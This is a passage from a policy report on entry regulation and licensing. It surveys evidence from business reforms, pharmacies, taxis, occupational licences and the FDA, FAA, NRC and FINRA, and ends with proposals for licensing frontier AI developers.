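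Firms founded after an office opened were about four percentage points less likely to survive for two years. Before the reform, about 83% of new firms survived that long. The four-point decline understates how much worse the extra firms did, meaning those that started only because of the reform, because most of the firms founded after an office opened would have started anyway. If the reform did not change those other firms' chances, the whole decline came from the extra firms. These were about one in seven of the new firms, so only around 55% of them would have survived. Branstetter and colleagues also had a smaller estimate of the decline, three points, which would put the figure at about 63%. Both estimates are imprecise, and extra competition may also have closed some of the other firms.

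Whether the new firms were less productive is less certain. By one method, sales per worker were about 10% lower in firms founded after an office opened, but the researchers' preferred method showed no difference. Wages appeared to be 2% to 3% lower, a gap that could be due to chance.

The old rules did, in a sense, screen out weak firms, but they did so through the cost of entry, and nobody inspected the firms' products or finances. When a small building firm closes after 18 months, most of the loss usually falls on its owner, who chose to take the risk. Branstetter and colleagues concluded that the old barriers had been inefficient. In their model, however, a newcomer never takes sales on which other firms were making a profit, so the model cannot produce excess entry. The reform brought in the firms with least to gain from entering, which are also the ones most likely to be surplus in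 a market that already has too many.

The effect on the national economy was small. Branstetter and colleagues estimated that offices in every county would have produced about 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs over two years, in a country with more than 400,000 unemployed. The programme cost little because it used existing offices and staff.

The Mexican and Portuguese reforms show that governments can safely remove a lot of general paperwork, but that doing so produces far fewer firms than advocates often claim. They provide no evidence about removing safety rules, because Mexico left risky industries out of its programme and Portugal excluded businesses that needed a special permit, mainly in finance, insurance and transport.

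### Limits on pharmacies and taxis

A cap on numbers matches the excess-entry models more closely. Belgium limited how many pharmacies could open in an area and fixed a generous margin on each medicine they sold. Schaumans and Verboven (2008), in *Entry and regulation*, modelled where pharmacies and doctors choose to set up and estimated what would happen without the limit. They concluded that the limit had reduced the number of pharmacies by more than half and the number of doctors by about 7%, because doctors' practices and pharmacies each do better with the other nearby.

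A cut of more than half doesn't prove that the limit was too strict, since the best cap in the worked market also removes four of the seven firms. Free entry would probably have produced too many pharmacies, because a generous fixed margin lets a pharmacy cover its costs with few customers and competition cannot push the price down.

In Schaumans and Verboven's other simulation, the government removes the limit and cuts the margin at the same time. Consumers gain a great deal, and the number of pharmacies does not fall. The limit was therefore not needed to keep medicines within reach, which was the public-interest argument for it. It mainly preserved the rents that the high margin created. An earlier comparison, *The regulation of pharmacists in Belgium and the Netherlands*, also found some support for a rent-seeking explanation, since many of the rules in both countries restricted entry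 or competition.

The main reason to doubt the Belgian result is that nobody has observed this market without the limit, so the estimate depends on a model of how pharmacies would behave. In Mexico and Portugal, economists could observe what happened after the rules changed.

New York's taxi medallions are the best-known licence cap. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours deregulation, reports in *Taxicab Cartels Restrict Entry into Market at the Expense of Consumers* that a 1937 law limited the city to 16,900 cabs, and that the number of licences later fell although the population grew. Between 2007 and 2013, the price of a medallion rose by 133% on average after inflation. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) recounts that the city auctioned 168 more medallions in February 2014, with a minimum bid of $650,000 each. Bids far outnumbered medallions, and the winners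 offered much more than the minimum.

These prices show that many more cabs would have entered at the regulated fare if the city had allowed it, but not that the cap was too low. In the worked example, a free licence is worth $3 million even when the number of firms is exactly right, and nothing when there are too many.

The best number of taxis is also harder to work out than the best number of launderettes, because an extra cab takes fares from other drivers and adds to traffic but shortens the wait for passengers. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz, in *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market*, estimated a model of New York's yellow cabs in which drivers and passengers have to find each other on the street. The more there are of both, the closer the nearest cab tends to be, so a market twice as large produces more than twice as many rides. Competition between booking platforms can therefore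 do harm, because two platforms that each have half the fleet will often send a cab from further away than a single platform would. This is an argument for having few platforms rather than few cabs, and it leaves out what a single platform might charge.

The 2014 taxi medallion auction followed Posner's advice to sell scarce licences instead of giving them away. The city stood to raise $109 million at the minimum bid alone. But buyers were paying for decades of protection from competition, and apps such as Uber soon let passengers avoid the cap. Medallion prices collapsed, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one could not repay their loans. Selling a licence at its full value therefore gives buyers a strong claim against any later reform. An annual fee would avoid much of this problem, since a driver could stop paying it when the licence lost its value.

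### Two markets where free entry was wasteful

American radio provides some of the strongest evidence that excess entry can be large. A new station costs money to run but takes many of its listeners from other stations, and advertisers gain little when the same people listen to a different station. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999), Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel used data on listening, advertising prices and the number of stations in American cities to estimate how many stations would have been best for broadcasters and advertisers together. Compared with that number, free entry wasted the equivalent of 45% of the industry's revenue. The remedy would be a yearly fee for each station, or fewer broadcasting licences. But listeners pay nothing, so the industry's revenue leaves out what they gain from more choice. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that if an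 additional hour of listening was worth about 15 cents to a listener, free entry would have produced the right number of stations. A regulator would need to know that value, which is very hard to measure, before closing any stations.

The waste among American estate agents had a different cause. They typically charged about 6% of a house's price, so selling a $300,000 house paid three times as much as selling a $100,000 one for roughly the same work. *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?* (2003), by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, compared American cities in 1980 and 1990. Where house prices had risen, more people became agents, each agent sold fewer houses, and agents' real earnings stayed about the same. The higher commissions had mostly paid for the time agents spent competing for clients. Hsieh and Moretti could not rule out that agents in expensive cities gave better service, though buyers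 there spent only slightly longer searching. Limiting the number of agents would reduce the waste, but sellers would still pay 6% and the remaining agents would keep the savings. Competition over commissions would address the cause. In the worked market, buyers get 8 if firms hold the price at 4, whether or not entry is capped, and 24.5 if firms compete as in the original example and entry is free.

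The Belgian pharmacies had the same problem, but there the state fixed the margin. In both markets, a protected price attracted, or would have attracted, too many firms, and limiting entry would address the excess entry without removing its cause, the protected price.

### Licences for occupations

An occupational licence could both reduce the supply of workers and improve the service. In his test, Stigler looked only at when states introduced licences. Later economists have tried to measure both effects.

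Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated the effects of licensing in the American workforce in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023). They compared the same occupations in states that license them and states that don't. Licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment by nearly 30%. To judge the effect on buyers, they checked whether employment had fallen as much as the higher price alone would predict. If it had fallen less, buyers presumably valued the service more when it was licensed.

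Buyers seemed to value licensed work more, by enough to offset about 80% of the increase in price. But workers had to spend time and money on training, and higher wages made up for only about 60% of that. Kleiner and Soltas estimate the overall loss at 12% of the occupation's surplus, which is the total gain to workers and buyers from its existence. Workers bore 70% of the loss and buyers 30%.

The estimated loss to workers, despite their higher wages, is an average over everyone who has to obtain the licence. New licensing laws often exempt people already in the occupation, who get the higher wage without paying for the training. A profession's current members can therefore benefit from a licence that makes the typical later entrant worse off, which could explain why a profession would ask for one.

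This result depends on how well the states without a licence show what would have happened in the licensing states if they had not required one. If states tend to license an occupation where it is already well paid or small, the estimates will exaggerate the effect. The study also provides little evidence about doctors, because every state licenses them. The most dangerous occupations are often licensed in every state, so the 12% loss is an average for occupations where the case for licensing is less clear.

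Early midwifery laws are one of the few cases economists can use to study licensing of dangerous work. Midwives attended about half of American births in 1900, and many had no formal training. Over the next four decades, some states and cities began to require a licence while others did not. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared maternal deaths before and after these laws with deaths in places whose rules had not changed. Requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Childbirth then killed between 600 and 900 American women for every 100,000 births, so the laws would have saved about 50 lives per 100,000 births.

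The main doubt is whether the same governments were improving maternal care in other ways at the time. If they were, some of the effect attributed to licensing would be due to better hospitals or public health nurses. But the finding is plausible, because infection was a major cause of death and midwives could prevent some infections through basic hygiene. An expectant mother could not easily tell which midwives knew this. Only a very large increase in fees would outweigh the lives saved.

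Licences seem to do much less for customers who hire a plumber or decorator online. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied a large American platform for home repairs and improvements in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024). The platform checked tradespeople's licences and showed the result on their profiles, sometimes after they had begun bidding for work, so the researchers could see whether customers became more likely to hire someone once the licence appeared. The licence made little difference, while prices and other customers' reviews mattered a great deal. In states with stricter licensing for a trade, fewer people competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

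Ratings are an incomplete measure of quality because a customer can see whether an electrician was punctual and the lights work, but not whether the wiring will cause a fire in ten years. The states may also differ in their housing or labour markets in ways that affect the comparison. The study is good evidence that customers with access to reviews don't take much notice of licences, but weaker evidence that licences don't improve safety.

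Two other American studies found that stricter rules did improve quality. Bradley Larsen, Ziao Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, judged secondary-school teachers by how selective their universities had been. Stricter requirements raised the standard of the weakest teachers and did not lower teacher quality in schools in poor areas. However, the selectivity of a teacher's university is only a rough guide to how well their pupils learn. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao (2011), in an *American Economic Review* article on child care, found that stricter rules for nurseries improved care, mainly in richer areas, and reduced the number of nurseries, mainly in poorer ones.

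### What the designs agree on and where they clash

These studies use different methods, but nearly all find that restricting entry raises prices or the incomes of those already in the market. Food cost slightly more where French boards approved fewer shops, Belgian pharmacists kept rents that would otherwise have gone to consumers, and American workers in licensed occupations earned more. In Mexico, easier entry appears to have lowered the incomes of existing owners, though the size of the effect is disputed. Public-choice economists predicted this pattern, and the evidence for it is much stronger in these studies than in the comparisons between countries.

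Higher prices alone do not show whether a restriction was a mistake. Only the studies of radio and estate agents set out to measure the waste that a restriction might prevent, and both found a lot. Neither clearly supports a cap on entry, however. The waste found in radio could disappear once the benefit to listeners is counted, and the estate agent study suggests more competition over commissions instead.

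The results on quality are mixed. Licensing saved mothers' lives and seems to have improved teaching and childcare, but it had no effect that users of a home-repair platform noticed. The most likely explanation is that the benefit depends on how much buyers can find out for themselves and how bad a mistake can be. Reviews were no help to a woman choosing a midwife in 1910, but they can do much of what a licence does when a bad job is visible to the customer and costs a few hundred dollars.

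All of the improvements in quality came from rules about training or the service. The French boards and the Belgian limit kept out good and bad applicants alike, and neither study found a benefit to consumers that would justify the higher cost. If the aim is to protect people from dangerous work, this evidence favours a standard that any competent applicant can meet, rather than a limit on the number of entrants.

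## The records of regulators proposed as models for AI

People who want checks on AI models before release usually point to an existing American regulator, most often the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Like midwife licensing, each of the four sets a standard that any firm may try to meet. None caps the number of firms the way taxi medallions cap the number of cabs.

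| Regulator | What needs permission | Who pays the regulator | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Each medicine | Drug companies and taxpayers | The company, through trials that FDA staff review |
| FAA | Each aircraft design and each production line | Taxpayers, largely through taxes on air travel | The manufacturer, whose employees also do many of the FAA's checks |
| NRC | Each reactor | Almost entirely applicants and reactor owners | The applicant, with review by NRC engineers |
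| FINRA | Each brokerage firm and each broker | Brokerage firms | The firm, with inspections by FINRA examiners |

### Medicines

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts how an American company in 1937 sold a liquid antibacterial drug that contained a poison used in antifreeze, killing more than 100 people. The company had tested only the drug's flavour, appearance and smell. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if officials raised no objection within a set time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that each drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

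A company now tests a drug on animals, then on a small group of volunteers and finally on larger groups of patients. FDA doctors and statisticians follow the trials and review the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the main cost of this system is the trials, not the agency's decision. The FDA's fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.3 million in 2025, while the trials can cost hundreds of millions, so the barrier to entry is almost entirely a compliance cost.

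*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of how the 1962 law affected the introduction of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 each year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier years, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire drop to the law.

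Having fewer new drugs would have helped patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would have stopped prescribing useless drugs as they gained experience, but drugs from before the law kept their share of sales. Hospitals, many of which had expert committees to choose what they bought, were slower to adopt these drugs. One year after launch, the drugs made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14% elsewhere. After four years, the hospital figure had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% elsewhere, so the experts had apparently come to agree with ordinary doctors. Peltzman concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones. He estimated that the net loss, excluding any effect on safety, was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

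It also attributed to the law the effects of everything else that changed in the early 1960s. Researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster would have made doctors and companies more cautious under any law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If America would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. In their more detailed estimates, the law multiplied that cost by 1.9 to 2.3. These estimates may be too low, because British companies also designed drugs for the American market. The comparison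 also relies on only two years of British data from before the law.

A later review weakened Peltzman's argument that doctors had quickly learned which drugs worked. Expert panels assembled by the National Academy of Sciences examined medicines introduced between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Many of these were combinations or copies of older drugs, which Peltzman had already assumed were worth no more than they cost. The review doesn't overturn his estimate, but it shows that ineffective products could stay on sale for years.

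Large drug companies had opposed the 1962 law, but some of them seem to have gained from it. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990), which also used Britain for comparison, found that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American companies, while the largest apparently benefited. The rules did not keep small companies out permanently, and such companies now originate more than half of the new drugs the FDA approves, often with money from venture investors or larger partners.

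Drug companies have paid substantial fees to the FDA since 1992, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines for its reviews. The fees cover about two-thirds of its spending on regulating human medicines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the early fee programme had gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. The fees may not be the only reason reviews became faster. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Daniel Carpenter also mentioned computers, extra staff and looser evidence requirements for some severe diseases.

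Deadlines may also harm drug safety. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems, though FDA officials disputed their data. The FDA's 2021 approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was a more direct sign of undue closeness to industry. None of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked, and two U.S. House committees later found that the approval process was "rife with irregularities".

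The FDA has also failed to keep out some dangerous drugs. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Companies often neglect the studies they promise to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

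Regulators can also be too cautious, because officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that both mistakes harm the public, but the public can identify the victims of a bad drug, while few people learn that a patient died waiting for a good one. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Andrei Shleifer blames this imbalance for the FDA's temporary halt to Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after a handful of blood clots among about seven million recipients. He sees no sign that a competitor was behind the halt.

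Even the FDA's most famous success, keeping thalidomide off the American market, is weaker evidence for strict rules than it looks, because officials did it under the 1938 law, before Congress tightened it. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* cites drug researchers who believe the tests required after 1962 would also have missed the danger, since only tests on the right strain of rodent would have revealed it. Cato opposes much of the FDA's power, but the argument doesn't depend on that position.

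### Why a neutral regulator can favour large firms

Larger drug companies get faster decisions from the FDA than smaller ones do. On Stigler's reasoning, this is a sign of capture. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) asked what would happen if no firm had political influence and all firms made equally good products.

In his model, officials watch harm accumulate during a drug's trials:

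X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random noise. Over time, the danger becomes easier to distinguish from the noise. Approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation, and a recall doesn't repair it. Waiting is therefore valuable, because officials might learn something that changes their decision. They approve a drug only when the benefit exceeds both the expected damage and the value of waiting.

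Officials' familiarity with a company shortens its wait for a decision. Suppose they measure their knowledge of a drug's danger by the precision of their estimate, which is one divided by its variance. Each month of review adds 1, and they want to reach 10 before deciding. If they start at 4 with a company that has submitted many drugs and at 1 with a newcomer, the familiar company waits six months and the newcomer nine, even if both drugs seem equally safe at the outset. In Carpenter's full model, which has no fixed target, a familiar company can get faster approval even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

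Pressure from patients can also help large companies. People with an untreatable disease campaign hard for the first drug, but campaign less once it is approved. Officials then take longer to review other drugs for the disease, even better ones. Large companies benefit because they often reach a new market first and can survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these explanations on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They estimated that the FDA's familiarity with a company accounted for 30% to 55% of large firms' advantage, and familiarity and early entry together for up to 70%. Measures of political influence, including lobbying budgets, did not consistently predict faster approval.

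This is good evidence against the simplest capture story, though companies may have influence that lobbying budgets don't measure. A company with many past applications may also be better at preparing them. The researchers had detailed company data for only 538 drugs, relatively few of which failed to win approval. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, which covers 1,080 drugs approved over a longer period, acknowledges that either capture or pressure from patients can explain faster regulatory treatment for the first companies in a market.

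Regulators' mistakes may also favour large or small firms without the agency intending it. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled companies that know more about their products than the regulator does. When testing is short, officials are more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good ones from small firms. When testing is long, the pattern reverses.

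Delay harms a newcomer equally whether it comes from capture or honest caution, but the remedies differ. Stricter lobbying rules would do little if an agency is slow because it knows less about new firms. Paying for more early testing of those firms' products might help.

### Aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA before it can sell a new airliner design. The FAA and the company agree on which rules the design must meet and how the company will show that it meets each one. *Certified Safe* bases its plan for AI mainly on this procedure and calls it remarkably successful, citing a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010.

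That figure is now out of date. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though the airliner's design was not to blame. The figure also excludes the 346 people who died in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft's design.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything in a modern airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make checks on its behalf. It once appointed these employees individually, but from 2009 a unit inside Boeing selected and managed them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially left about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had left 87% of them to the company.

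Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful but let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before both crashes. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, so officials had trouble judging the combined effect of the changes.

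A House committee blamed concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA in its final report of September 2020. It described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. An earlier committee appointed by the transport secretary found that the FAA had followed its procedures, and supported delegating such work to manufacturers. Both findings can be true, since the FAA may have followed procedures that gave it too little information.

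Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator can be deceived without being captured, so the crashes alone don't prove capture. The overruling of the experts is stronger evidence and points to corrosive capture, which weakens rules instead of keeping out rivals.

The certification rules also gave Boeing an advantage over any newcomer. The FAA approved the MAX as a variant of the 737, whose original certificate dated from 1967, so Boeing didn't have to meet every current requirement for a new aircraft. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required Southwest's pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing therefore had a strong incentive to make the changes from earlier 737s look small.

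The United States had three makers of large airliners in the 1970s and has had one since 1997. Lockheed stopped making them after heavy losses, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas. An airliner costs billions to develop, and each maker has to sell hundreds to recover the money, so the market would support very few firms even without certification.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and limited delegation for critical new features. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA then limited Boeing's production of the aircraft to 38 a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025. The FAA could still severely restrict a dominant company to which it had deferred, but it did so only after the accidents.

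### Nuclear power

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and license private nuclear power. Critics argued that it put promotion ahead of regulation. In the mid-1960s, for example, the AEC updated a study of how much damage a severe accident could do, but did not release it until 1973. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

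For decades, a company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so it could spend billions on a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to operate it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles more of the licensing questions before construction.

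Applicants pay for the NRC's time at a standard rate of over $300 an hour, and they also have to prepare the evidence. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours on its first application for design approval. NRC staff approved the design in 2020, but the customers for the first plant cancelled it in 2023 after its expected cost rose.

American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered none for about three decades afterward. Licensing was only part of the reason. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and construction costs soared. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. They attributed the rising cost of containment buildings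 only partly to safety rules. But some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Similarly, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia would have been late and expensive even if the NRC had approved them instantly. The NRC took about four years to license them, and the companies took about eleven more to build them. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original budget.

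The imbalance that makes drug officials cautious explains the NRC's caution better than capture does. An NRC official would face public blame for a reactor accident but almost none for a reactor that was never built. If incumbents had captured the NRC to keep out competitors, some of them should have prospered. Instead, several American companies stopped selling large reactors, and Westinghouse, which designed the new Vogtle reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. Owners of old reactors might have gained from the lack of new ones, but cheap gas forced some to close their plants in the 2010s. Coal and gas producers did benefit, but there is little evidence that they wrote the NRC's rules.

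Radiation from an American commercial reactor is not known to have killed any member of the public, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But power companies burned more coal and gas in place of the reactors that were never built. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. The American figure could be quite different, but a safety record limited to nuclear accidents omits such deaths.

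The NRC has sometimes been lenient with existing plants. In 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to contain the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay. A regulator can be very demanding with new reactors and still be too lenient with existing ones, where caution has an immediate cost to a company it knows.

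Congress and the president have since pushed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed it to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks, and led it to cut its hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite most of its rules. NRC staff finished their safety review of a new reactor in Wyoming that December, about 18 months after accepting the application.

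Trump also told the Energy Department to authorise at least three test reactors without NRC licences. This partly reverses the 1974 reform, because the department also promotes nuclear power. Faster decisions show that some of the earlier delay was avoidable. Judging their effect on safety will take much longer, because serious accidents are rare and most of the new reactors are not yet running.

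### Securities

Most American brokerage firms must join FINRA before they can deal with the public. FINRA checks a new firm's finances, managers and business plan, and has 180 days to decide. Individual brokers have to pass exams. Member firms fund FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. People from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

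FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it formed in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Small firms often complain about the cost of its rules, which may have driven some out. The financial crisis and cheap online trading also hurt them, and many brokers became investment advisers, whom FINRA doesn't oversee. The decline alone is therefore weak evidence of capture.

FINRA's record on protecting investors is mixed. After Bernard Madoff's fraud was exposed in 2008, a committee of FINRA's board found that examiners had missed chances to investigate, though much of his business lay outside FINRA's authority. The committee was more critical of the response to Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, about which FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005.

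*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, uses FINRA's public records to study misconduct among financial advisers. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA gives investors useful information by publishing these records, but it also lets many repeat offenders keep working.

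Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body for AI similar to FINRA in July 2026, and critics quickly raised FINRA's record. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that pay for it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than full compliance. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firm as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but if the power was needed, it is hard to explain why FINRA didn't use it even once that year.

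None of this proves that industry funding caused the leniency. The SEC, which is not funded by members, also investigated Madoff several times and failed to stop him. FINRA can also impose large penalties. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time. But Robinhood was a fairly new competitor, so the case doesn't show that FINRA is equally tough on long-established firms.

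Nguyen and colleagues compare the proposed funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the process that defines what counts as safe. A body that relied on a few AI developers for funding would also have more to fear from upsetting any of them than FINRA does, because FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of members and can lose one without much damage to its budget.

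Other objections concern FINRA's access to the firms it regulates and its ability to check what they do. A brokerage must open its books to FINRA to stay in business. AI companies currently decide how much of a model outside evaluators may see, and Hassabis suggested that they submit models voluntarily at first. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio criticised this part of the plan. According to Kahn, he understood the practical case for starting this way but wanted independent audits of compliance and a clear plan for making the system compulsory. Nguyen and colleagues add that the science of testing advanced models is unsettled. A FINRA examiner can check whether a client's money is in the account, but a test that finds no dangerous ability in a model may have missed one.

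In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An industry body for AI might likewise need a government agency to confirm its most serious penalties before they took effect, which could delay action against a dangerous model already in use.

### The missing comparisons

Advocates choose these four regulators because they are well known and still exist. Few people propose the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler criticised for shutting out new airlines and which Congress abolished in 1985. A list of models that leaves out such failures makes licensing look better than it usually is. Critics can also be selective, by citing only the 737 MAX or the cancelled reactors.

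We therefore can't infer from the four histories how often licensing leads to capture. They show that familiarity, excessive caution, deception and undue influence can all affect agencies that require prior approval, sometimes the same agency. Moss and Carpenter reach a similar view of capture in general, writing that the most extreme diagnoses of it "no longer have compelling evidence behind them".

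Nobody can observe how American medicine would have fared since 1962 without the FDA, or how aviation would have fared without the FAA. The best available evidence comes from cases in which the government removed one rule and kept others. Congress let new airlines compete freely from 1978, but the FAA's safety rules stayed in place, and the accident rate continued its long decline. Limiting the number of airlines was evidently not necessary to make flying safer.

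In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its approval requirements. After the change, innovation increased, small firms became more active, and reports of harm fell, most of all for the riskiest devices. Rogers suggests that manufacturers took more care because patients could sue them more easily once the stricter approval no longer shielded them. The FDA had picked devices it considered safe enough to deregulate, so other devices might not do as well. Lawsuits can also only make a company more careful if someone can trace the harm to its product and the company can afford to pay.

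## Proposals to license or approve frontier AI developers

In 2023 the leading American proposals would have required AI developers to hold a licence, much as a brokerage must belong to FINRA. By December 2026 most proposals that required permission required it for each model instead, as drug approval applies to each medicine. The laws that American states had passed mostly required developers to publish information. None of the main proposals limits the number of developers.

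### Licences held by the developer

When Altman testified in May 2023, he asked for an agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted outside auditors to check the models. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework built on the same idea. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework gave no numerical threshold for licensing. It called for conflict-of-interest rules to protect the body from capture.

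Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a more detailed case that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted governments to set and enforce safety standards for the most capable models and to require developers to register and report. The strongest option they discussed was requiring a licence to release such a model, or even to train one. They warned that licensing could strengthen the leading companies and that those companies might capture the regulator.

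Enthusiasm for this approach then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 and federal officials' later opposition even to states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The measures lawmakers have agreed on since then mostly require developers to write and publish safety plans.

The closest thing to a developer licence in the 2026 bills is a register. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would set several tiers of duties for developers. A large developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model until it had filed a statement and paid a fee. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill lists no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The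 fee covers only the cost of running the register. The penalty for operating without a filing is $10,000 a day. A company in this tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or more than $900,000 a day, so the penalty would add about 1% to its costs.

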